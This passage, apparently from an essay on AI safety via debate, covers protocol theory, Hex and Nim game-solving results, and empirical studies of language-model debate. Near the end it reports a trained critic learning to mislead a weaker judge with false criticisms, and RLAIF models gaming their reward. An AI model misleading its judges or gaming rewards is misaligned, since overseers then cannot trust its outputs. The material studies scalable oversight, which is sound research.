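Take the answers that Alice claims for her subclaims. A sensitive block is a set of these answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were reversed. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, with the condition that the blocks containing any one answer may have a total weight of at most 1. The largest possible total is ρ:

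ρ = max Σ w_B, where the weights of the blocks containing answer i add up to at most 1, for every i

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear conditions. Every linear program has a twin with the same optimal value, called its dual. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of at least 0 on each subclaim, so that the weights within every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and makes the total as small as possible:

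ρ = min Σ t_i, where the weights of the answers in block B add up to at least 1, for every B

In the example with 60 studies, Alice claims that 40 support her. A sensitive block must contain at least 10 of those 40. We divide the 40 into four groups of ten and give each group weight 1, for a total of 4. In the dual, we give each of the 40 studies weight 1/10. Every sensitive block then has weight at least 1, and the total is again 4. Since the two totals agree, both are optimal, and ρ = 4.

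| Rule | Answers that Alice claims | False answers needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 60 | 40 true | 10 | 4 |
| More than half of 99 | 50 true | 1 | 50 |
| All of 60 (AND) | 60 true | 1 | 60 |

The rule alone doesn't determine ρ. A majority vote is stable when the majority is large, but one decided by a single vote is nearly as fragile as AND.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

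In the new protocol, Bob gives no probabilities. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply what she said about the claim.
2. Bob computes ρ for her answers. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the total of the weights. The debate continues with that subclaim.

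After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

Suppose her first claim was wrong. Since her answers imply it, some of them must be wrong too. Correcting all the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Bob doesn't know which block, but every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1 and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same is true at every level, so he catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d).

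In the majority example, a lying Alice must be wrong about at least 10 of the 40 studies she calls supportive, so Bob catches her at least a quarter of the time by picking one of the 40. With AND, his chance may be only 1 in 60, and if she calls 50 out of 99 studies supportive, it may be only 1 in 50. If the limit on ρ is 4, she can't use either of the last two arguments.

With five levels of 60 subclaims each and ρ = 4, the tree has 777.6 million final subclaims, and Bob catches a lie at least once in 1,024 debates on average. After about 4,700 debates, his chance of catching it is 99 percent. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim never loses, so a single loss exposes a liar. Li and colleagues describe ρ as a trade-off between allowing more sensitive arguments and needing fewer debates to check them.

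The trade-off is severe even for simple arguments. "The data are sound, and they support the conclusion" is an AND of two claims, so ρ = 2. After twenty levels of such steps, Bob's chance is about one in a million, the same as if he had guessed in the debate about the composite number. A lower limit on ρ would avoid this but rule out every step that requires two claims to both be true.

| | Prover-estimator debate | The protocol of Li and colleagues |
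|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice, against any Bob | Expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) | Always wins |
| Honest Bob | Has a suitable strategy for each Alice | Has one strategy for every Alice |
| Bob's guarantee applies | On average over many questions | To every question she answers wrongly |
| Bob has to find | Probabilities she can't exploit | The weights t_i |

In prover-estimator debate, Alice could answer every question of some rare kind wrongly and barely change the averages. In the new protocol, Bob has a single strategy whose guarantee covers each question separately, and he doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true. The linear program may be hard to solve for complicated rules, because there can be up to about 2^q sensitive blocks, but the weights are obvious for majority and AND.

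His guarantee is weak in any single debate, though. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a lying Alice may win 1,023 times out of 1,024. The honest side has a clear advantage only if we repeat the debate and rule against Alice if she loses even once.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose Bob and the judge are both honest and work together. They can see the whole tree of subclaims, talk to Alice as much as they like, and put m questions to the human-judgment oracle. If every split in the tree has a ρ of at least the given value, then some other set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the probability that Bob and the judge accept the claim by at most m/ρ^d.

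The proof uses how often they ask each final question. Since they can ask only m in total, there is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if flipped and that they examine with probability at most m/ρ^d. If we flip exactly those answers, they usually don't notice.

Being right 90 percent of the time in both cases takes at least 0.8ρ^d questions, which is 820 for ρ = 4 and five levels. The protocol needs about 2,360 debates, with one question each, to catch a lie 90 percent of the time, so there isn't much room for improvement.

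The bound assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgment is a black box that can only answer questions. If an AND of 60 subclaims led to the same question 60 times, one answer would settle them all. Treating judgment as a black box lets the proof reverse some answers without changing the others. Real judgments are often related. For example, a person who rejects one study for its method will probably reject another that used the same method. A protocol that could rely on such links might need fewer questions.

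Barnes and Christiano had feared that debate would be limited to random search. The new protocol formalizes that search, and the lower bound shows that little else is possible with black-box judgment.

### What happens with a QBF

We can apply this protocol to Alice's claim that a QBF is true by treating each choice of a bit as a claim with two subclaims, one for each value.

At a "there is" node, she has to say that at least one branch is true. If the node is false, both branches are false, so Bob can follow a branch she calls true and be sure that she is wrong about it, which gives ρ = 1. At a "for all" node, she has to say that both branches are true. If the node is false, there may be only one false branch, and Bob can only guess which it is, so ρ = 2.

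For example, the formula ∃x ∀y : x = y is false, because whatever x is, y can have the other value. Alice claims it is true, with x = 0. She then has to claim that x = y holds for y = 0, which is correct, and for y = 1, which isn't. Bob tosses a coin to choose which of these two claims to challenge, so he catches her half the time.

With n "for all" bits, his chance can be as low as 1 in 2ⁿ. For a formula with 200 bits, half of them "for all", that is 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a trillion debates a second, he would wait about 40 billion years on average. This is far better than searching all 2²⁰⁰ leaves, because he can follow Alice's claims at the "there is" nodes. If she claims that the formula is false, the two kinds of node swap roles.

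In this small example, Bob can see which branch is false, so he would choose it instead of tossing a coin. In the 2018 theorem, he can find the false branch in every formula because his computing power is unlimited. The new theorem guarantees a Bob with limited computing power only the result he would get by guessing.

The protocol lets Bob be honest without solving the game, but to defend a true claim, an honest Alice must solve every position she makes a statement about. At every node she has to say whether each of the two branches is true. For the first bit of a 200-bit formula, that means deciding two formulas with 199 bits each, and all known general methods for this take exponential time.

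The odds are worse for Hex. If Alice claims that opening in the centre wins on an 11 by 11 board, she has to claim that she can win after each of Bob's 120 replies, then after each of his next 118, and so on. If only one reply at each step refutes her, Bob has about a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of guessing them all.

### Beyond black-box judgment

Li and colleagues suggest two ways a protocol might go further. The first is to use what the debaters can and can't compute. In their protocol, Bob doesn't use his ability to solve the problems Alice can solve, and he treats her as if she had unlimited computing power. They leave open whether he could exploit her limits.

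The second is to use what is inside the black box. Their lower bound doesn't apply to QBFs, for example, because anyone can read the condition at the leaves. Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful prover. The method turns the formula into a polynomial, which is still defined when we replace a bit with a larger number. For each bit, the prover states how the value depends on that bit, and the judge substitutes a random number instead of choosing between 0 and 1. A false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every number, so the judge nearly always keeps following the lie, whereas Bob would lose track of it half the time. The honest prover still has to do the hard computation.

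Li and colleagues doubt that this can work for human judgment, because somebody would have to "read the code" behind it. They leave open the possibility that a weaker assumption about human answers could lead to better protocols.

Chen and colleagues work out what a single prover can do if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions the program asks and the other the answers. She then proves that the program accepts with these answers. The judge picks a random point and checks with a single query whether the two polynomials agree with the oracle there. If even one answer is false, this check fails at almost every point. The guarantee covers only provers limited to polynomial time and depends on a standard cryptographic assumption.

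A database such as a copy of the web can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. It is much less likely that human judgment can be, because the random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question that a person could answer.

Their other result, for programs whose output stays the same when a small share of answers are wrong, is closer to the protocol of Li and colleagues. If a program tolerates errors in a share ε of its answers, ρ is at most 1/ε, so at most 100 if it tolerates errors in 1 percent of them. ρ can also be small when a single answer is decisive. Suppose a claim requires an ethics approval as well as support from more than half of 60 studies, and Alice says that 40 of them support it. One false answer out of 61 can reverse the conclusion, and a judge who checks answers at random checks the approval one time in 61. With a weight of 1 on the approval and 1/10 on each of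 the 40 studies, ρ is 5, and Bob checks the approval a fifth of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that we could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they leave open how to make this idea precise. It protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can choose which answers to falsify. If a contract has 100 passages that must all be acceptable, she has to falsify 1 answer in 100. If we ask 101 people about every passage, she has to falsify 51 of the 10,100 answers, all about a single passage. The share she has to falsify drops from 1% to about 0.5%, so by this measure repeating the questions makes the program less robust.

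## What real players achieve in games with a known winner, and in debates

We can prove that a player has a winning strategy without knowing how often she will win. In some board games we can find out by watching actual games, because we know which player can force a win and the referee makes no mistakes. Hex is a good place to start because the first player has a winning strategy on every symmetric board, and larger boards are harder to play.

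### Solving Hex one board at a time

Nash's proof covers all symmetric boards at once, but people have had to look for winning openings one board size at a time. Pawlewicz and Hayward (2013), in *solving 10x10 hex*, list the milestones. A program by Enderton solved openings on the 6 by 6 board in 1995. In 2001 Jing Yang, working without a solving program, settled 17 of the 49 openings on the 7 by 7 board, and in the next two years he found winning openings on 8 by 8 and 9 by 9. The computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta later used computers to settle every opening on the 8 by 8 board, in 2009, and the 9 by 9 board, in 2012. In March 2013 its program showed that the most central opening wins on a 10 by 10 board.

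The program looks for a complete proof that covers every reply by the loser. It avoids most of the work by recognising patterns, such as the pairs of cells that guarantee a connection. These let it identify a win long before the chain is finished and ignore any reply that doesn't interfere with the winning pattern. It also ranks the moves in each position and starts with the most promising. In an example by Pawlewicz and Hayward, a position has six possible moves and the program starts with four. When one of them loses, it adds the fifth. The fifth also loses, but the program then finds that the second move wins, so it never examines the sixth.

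*Expected Work Search* (2024), a paper about a general method for solving games, reports that the method examined over 93 million positions to solve the 6 by 6 Hex board without any knowledge of the game. With basic Hex patterns, it examined 26 positions to solve the same board, and it solved the 8 by 8 board in less than four minutes.

Even with the best patterns, the work grows quickly. These are the numbers of calls to the solver that Pawlewicz and Hayward give for the most central opening:

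| Board | Calls to the solver |
|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0 |
| 6 by 6 | 2 |
| 7 by 7 | 68 |
| 8 by 8 | 19,554 |
| 9 by 9 | 912,352 |
| 10 by 10 | 5,821,097,789 |

The central opening in Hex on the 10 by 10 board took almost 64 days to solve on 24 parallel threads. Openings near the edge can be much harder, and one on the 9 by 9 board took over 110 days. Pawlewicz and Hayward's table has only question marks for 11 by 11. The last two increases in board size multiplied the number of calls by about 47 and 6,400, so if time grew in proportion, the 11 by 11 board would take between 8 and 1,100 years on the same machine.

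Faster computers would shorten that, but *Expected Work Search* still gave 10 by 10 as the state of the art in 2024. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, count four known winning openings on that board, which agrees with the two that Hayward lists if we include each opening's twin under rotation. They also found more than 100 new patterns. In a test on four 8 by 8 openings, their preferred combination of improvements shrank the search by 5 percent in total for three openings and enlarged it by 20 percent for the fourth.

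A small head start makes a winning strategy in Hex much easier to find. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) describes an explicit win on the 11 by 11 board for a first player who begins with two stones instead of one. The relevant region was too large for a solver, so the proof divides it into parts and handles each separately. Henderson and Hayward had already found a different win with two stones. Their method works on an n by n board for a player who starts with k stones if 6k − 1 is at least n, so four stones are enough on a 19 by 19 board.

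### Playing well without a proof

Programs can play Hex well on boards that nobody has solved. The Alberta group's program MoHex evaluates moves by playing out many games from each position. It won the gold medal at the Computer Olympiads from 2009 to 2018, also using neural networks in later years. The University of Alberta's *hexwiki* rates MoHex stronger than most humans on boards up to 13 by 13.

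*NeuroHex* (Young, Vasan and Hayward, 2016) describes a neural network trained to play Hex on the 13 by 13 board without any search. After two weeks of games against itself, the network played against MoHex, which had one second per move. NeuroHex won 20.4 percent of the games in which it moved first and 2.1 percent of the others. It therefore lost about four out of five games that it started with a theoretical win, while MoHex won 97.9 percent of the games in which it had that advantage. The known winner can thus be nearly certain to win or quite likely to lose, depending on who is playing, although both programs did much better when they moved first.

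Newer programs are stronger still. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four general-purpose players, two of them with a tree search, against KataHex, a neural network program built for Hex. All four scored 0.0 percent on the 13 by 13 board. KataHex is therefore far better than those players, but the test can't show how close it is to perfect play, because no perfect player exists for comparison.

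Players use the swap rule to offset the advantage of moving first. Matthew Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* sorts openings into weak, strong and fair. If you open with a strong move, your opponent swaps, and if you open with a weak one, you are stuck with it, so the best choice is an opening as close to fair as possible. In theory every opening either wins or loses, so an opening is fair only for players who can't tell which it does. On a 9 by 9 board, a second player with the Alberta group's results could look up whether to swap, but she would still have to win the game.

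### What more computation buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much computation it takes to play Hex well. He used AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns a game from scratch by playing itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to find better moves. The network then learns from the games played with this search.

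Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and saved 2,800 versions at various stages of training. The saved versions played about 700 million games against each other, without the swap rule. He used the results to calculate Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. He set perfect play at zero by having the best networks play against MoHex, which plays perfectly on these boards.

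Over 128 games, the best networks did about as well as MoHex. The players took turns moving first, so a perfect player should win half its games against another. On the 9 by 9 board, a network reached a rating of −50 after about three hours of training on one graphics card, which means it should win about 43 percent of its games against a perfect player. It can't win when the perfect player moves first, so it must win about 86 percent of the games in which it moves first. By comparison, proving the result of a single opening on that board could take months.

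Training also becomes more expensive on larger boards, but more slowly than proof. Jones found these regularities:

- The computation needed for perfect play grows sevenfold when the board gets one row and one column larger.
- The computation needed to do any better than random play grows fourfold.
- Between these two points, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time.

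Results on smaller boards also predicted results on larger ones well. If the sevenfold growth per row continued, near-perfect play would take about six days of training on the 11 by 11 board and about 100,000 years on 19 by 19, using the same graphics card. These figures are extrapolated from boards of at most 81 cells, and there is no perfect player to check them against on the larger boards. The growth is exponential, so if it continued, perfect play would be infeasible on large enough boards.

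Players can also use more computation during the game. On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. Performance improved smoothly, with no jump that might suggest a network had suddenly discovered a general rule for winning. Jones compares the two-thirds figure to a game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as her opponent wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps each network has a number of strategies proportional to its computation, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

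*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. These results don't measure how often the first player wins between equally strong limited players. Jones averaged over both colours to keep the first move from affecting the ratings, so his two-thirds figure measures the advantage of having more computation, not of being on the winning side.

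A player can also have a good record against particular opponents without having a winning strategy. Zhou and Riis (2022) point out in *Impartial Games* that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, is vulnerable to attacks designed to exploit its weaknesses.

### A simple rule that self-play didn't find

Zhou and Riis tested AlphaZero's method on Nim, a game with a simple winning strategy. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

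To find a winning move, we write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. The player to move loses against good play if every count is even. Otherwise she can win by making all the counts even. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
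| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last counts are odd. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes them 0 and 4, so this move wins. The opponent's next move will change at least one column's count from even to odd, and the first player can then make all the counts even again. With 50 heaps the calculation is longer but still trivial for a computer.

Zhou and Riis had expected a successful learner to handle more than 50 heaps, but their program learned to play well only with fewer than ten. On larger boards, the network's suggested moves and its estimates of who was winning were often no better than guesses. Changing the training settings made little difference.

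The difficulty is that whether a count is odd or even depends on every heap. Suppose a game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and we later cover the last heap, knowing only that it has between 0 and 7 counters left. Whatever the sizes of the other three heaps, exactly one of the eight possible sizes makes the position a loss for the player to move, so we can't learn anything about who is winning from the visible heaps. In Go or chess, we can usually get some idea of who is winning from part of the board, and a network can start from that and improve.

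Self-play makes matters worse. The network learns from the results of its own games, and when it plays badly, the player who should have won often loses, so the network learns from wrong labels. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels stopped networks from learning to tell whether a moderately long string contains an odd number of ones. Without useful estimates, the search can't find better moves, so the next round of training data doesn't improve. On small boards, search and memory can make up for this.

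Training produced almost perfect play in Hex on small boards, although nobody knows a general rule for winning. In Nim, the winning rule fits in two sentences, and a player who learns it some other way needs no training, but training failed to find it. So even if an honest debater has a feasible winning strategy, we can't assume that self-play will find it.

### A grandmaster with a queen against a rook

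In chess, a king and queen can almost always beat a king and rook. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes how Ken Thompson computed a database of all positions with these four pieces for his chess machine Belle. There are at most about 34 million such positions, counting who is to move, so a computer can label them all by backward induction. Belle could then defend perfectly with the rook. At a tournament in New Jersey, Thompson and others invited strong players to try to win with the queen. The players said it was easy, but they failed "again and again".

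One of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. ChessBase places these events in the early 1980s, but *Browne v Belle* (DavidMMIX) and *Mark Rubery Chess* (Rubery) date his games to 1978. Under the rules of chess, Browne had 50 moves to give checkmate or capture the rook. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer chess*, he agreed to a draw after 45 moves, when he was 17 moves from checkmate and couldn't win the rook in the remaining five.

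Browne studied the ending and came back a week later. He started from a position he could win in 30 moves and captured the rook on the fiftieth, the last move allowed. DavidMMIX points out that during the last 16 moves Browne repeatedly left Belle in positions where any move made its defence worse. After a week's study, he had learned enough of the strategy to win, but he took 20 more moves than necessary.

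Two games by one player are little evidence of how often people win this ending, but ChessBase's account suggests that his trouble was typical. Rubery explains that the ending has a reputation for being easy because, in ordinary tournaments, the player with the rook usually doesn't know the best defence. A method that beats such defenders may fail against a perfect one. Browne's first game is a real example of a danger in debate, that an opponent on the losing side can use greater knowledge to hold out until time runs out.

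### Debates between language models

Losses in debates between language models are harder to interpret than losses in Hex. If the first player loses a game of Hex, she must have made a mistake, and on a small enough board a solver can find it. If the debater with the right answer loses, it may have missed a good argument, or the judge may have failed to understand one. Or perhaps no argument of the permitted length would have convinced that judge, since nobody has shown that the honest side has a winning strategy in these debates.

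The honest side in a debate may not be trying to be honest. In one set-up in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers assign each model one of two statements to defend over three rounds. They tell both models to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, to remember that winning is the main goal, and never to concede. The "honest" model is the one assigned the correct statement. In the human debates at OpenAI, by contrast, the honest debater had to be honest throughout.

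Many trials give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), both debaters read a text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the debate. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The paper uses two measures that are easy to confuse:

- A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. The debaters swap sides so that neither benefits from having the easier answers.
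- Judge accuracy is the share of debates between two copies of the same model in which the judge picks the right answer.

A high win rate shows that a debater is persuasive, but it doesn't show that debate leads to the truth. If one model beat another from both sides of every question, its win rate would be 100 percent, but the judge would be right only half the time. Judge accuracy is a more useful measure here. When a model debates a copy of itself, one copy always defends the right answer, so judge accuracy is also the honest side's win rate against an equally capable opponent.

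*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which takes its win-rate measure from Khan and colleagues (2024), found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. This could help the honest side on questions where the models' beliefs are mostly right, but it would help the other side just as much where a model is confidently wrong.

In early trials, debate often didn't help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reviews this work. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate QuALITY questions for one or two turns, and the judges' accuracy didn't improve significantly. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled people helped but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. These results suggest that the players' skill matters, as it does in Hex.

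*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy as ways to help judges decide whether factual claims are true. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer unopposed. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were people and language models, some of which imitated particular kinds of people. Debate did better than consultancy with every type of judge.

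| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model | 70.7% |
| Models imitating people, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| Models imitating people, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The difference between the first two judges isn't statistically significant, and people did about as well as those two. So the side with the wrong answer won between about a fifth and a third of the debates. Consultancy is also fairly easy for debate to beat, because a judge who hears only a consultant with the wrong answer never hears the case for the right one.

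An accuracy of 70 percent can mean two different things. If the honest side has a 70 percent chance of winning on every question, we could hold 101 independent debates about each question, go with the majority, and be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if the honest side always wins on 70 percent of the questions and always loses on the rest, repetition doesn't help, and training on the lost questions would reward the wrong answers. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to repeat debates and report results for each question separately.

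### Trained debaters

The 2018 proposal was about systems trained to win debates, so trials with models not trained to debate test only part of it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models by having them debate themselves about long texts. Judges answered questions more accurately after debates between models that were better at winning. The researchers found no such relationship for consultants, which were trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. They also found signs that debate training led to stronger and more informative arguments.

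More training can still teach a model to exploit the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns to produce answers that another model rates highly. Its answers may become more accurate at first, then less accurate as it learns to get high ratings for wrong ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares RLAIF with training by debate. With debate, the judge continued to perform well during training, and the answers' accuracy reached a higher peak and didn't fall afterwards.

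Other experiments from 2026 had less encouraging results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes one with a similar design, in which models solved mathematical problems and a weaker model judged their answers. The answers became more accurate, but the critic, which was meant to find errors, learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms. In another experiment, a round of criticism made judgments more accurate, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic also fails to find the error in an obfuscated argument, but in these experiments it may lack the ability to find even an easy one.

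In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge gives a separate verdict on each debater, with a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and may find both right or both wrong. In one published debate, the judge rejected both answers with a confidence of 0.7. A judge who always has to name a winner will reward a wrong answer when both debaters are wrong. Separate verdicts avoid this only when the judge can recognise that both are wrong. The paper concludes that debate helps weak judges. It compares debate with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answers, and the second comparison is a better test of whether the arguments help.

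*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reaches a different conclusion about such judges. The two papers may both be right, since a judge may give better rewards on average without being able to correct its own mistaken first impression. But the second result is a reason for caution about trials that use a weak model in place of a human judge. If good arguments correct people's judgments but not the model's, the honest side may lose in the trial with arguments that would have convinced a person.
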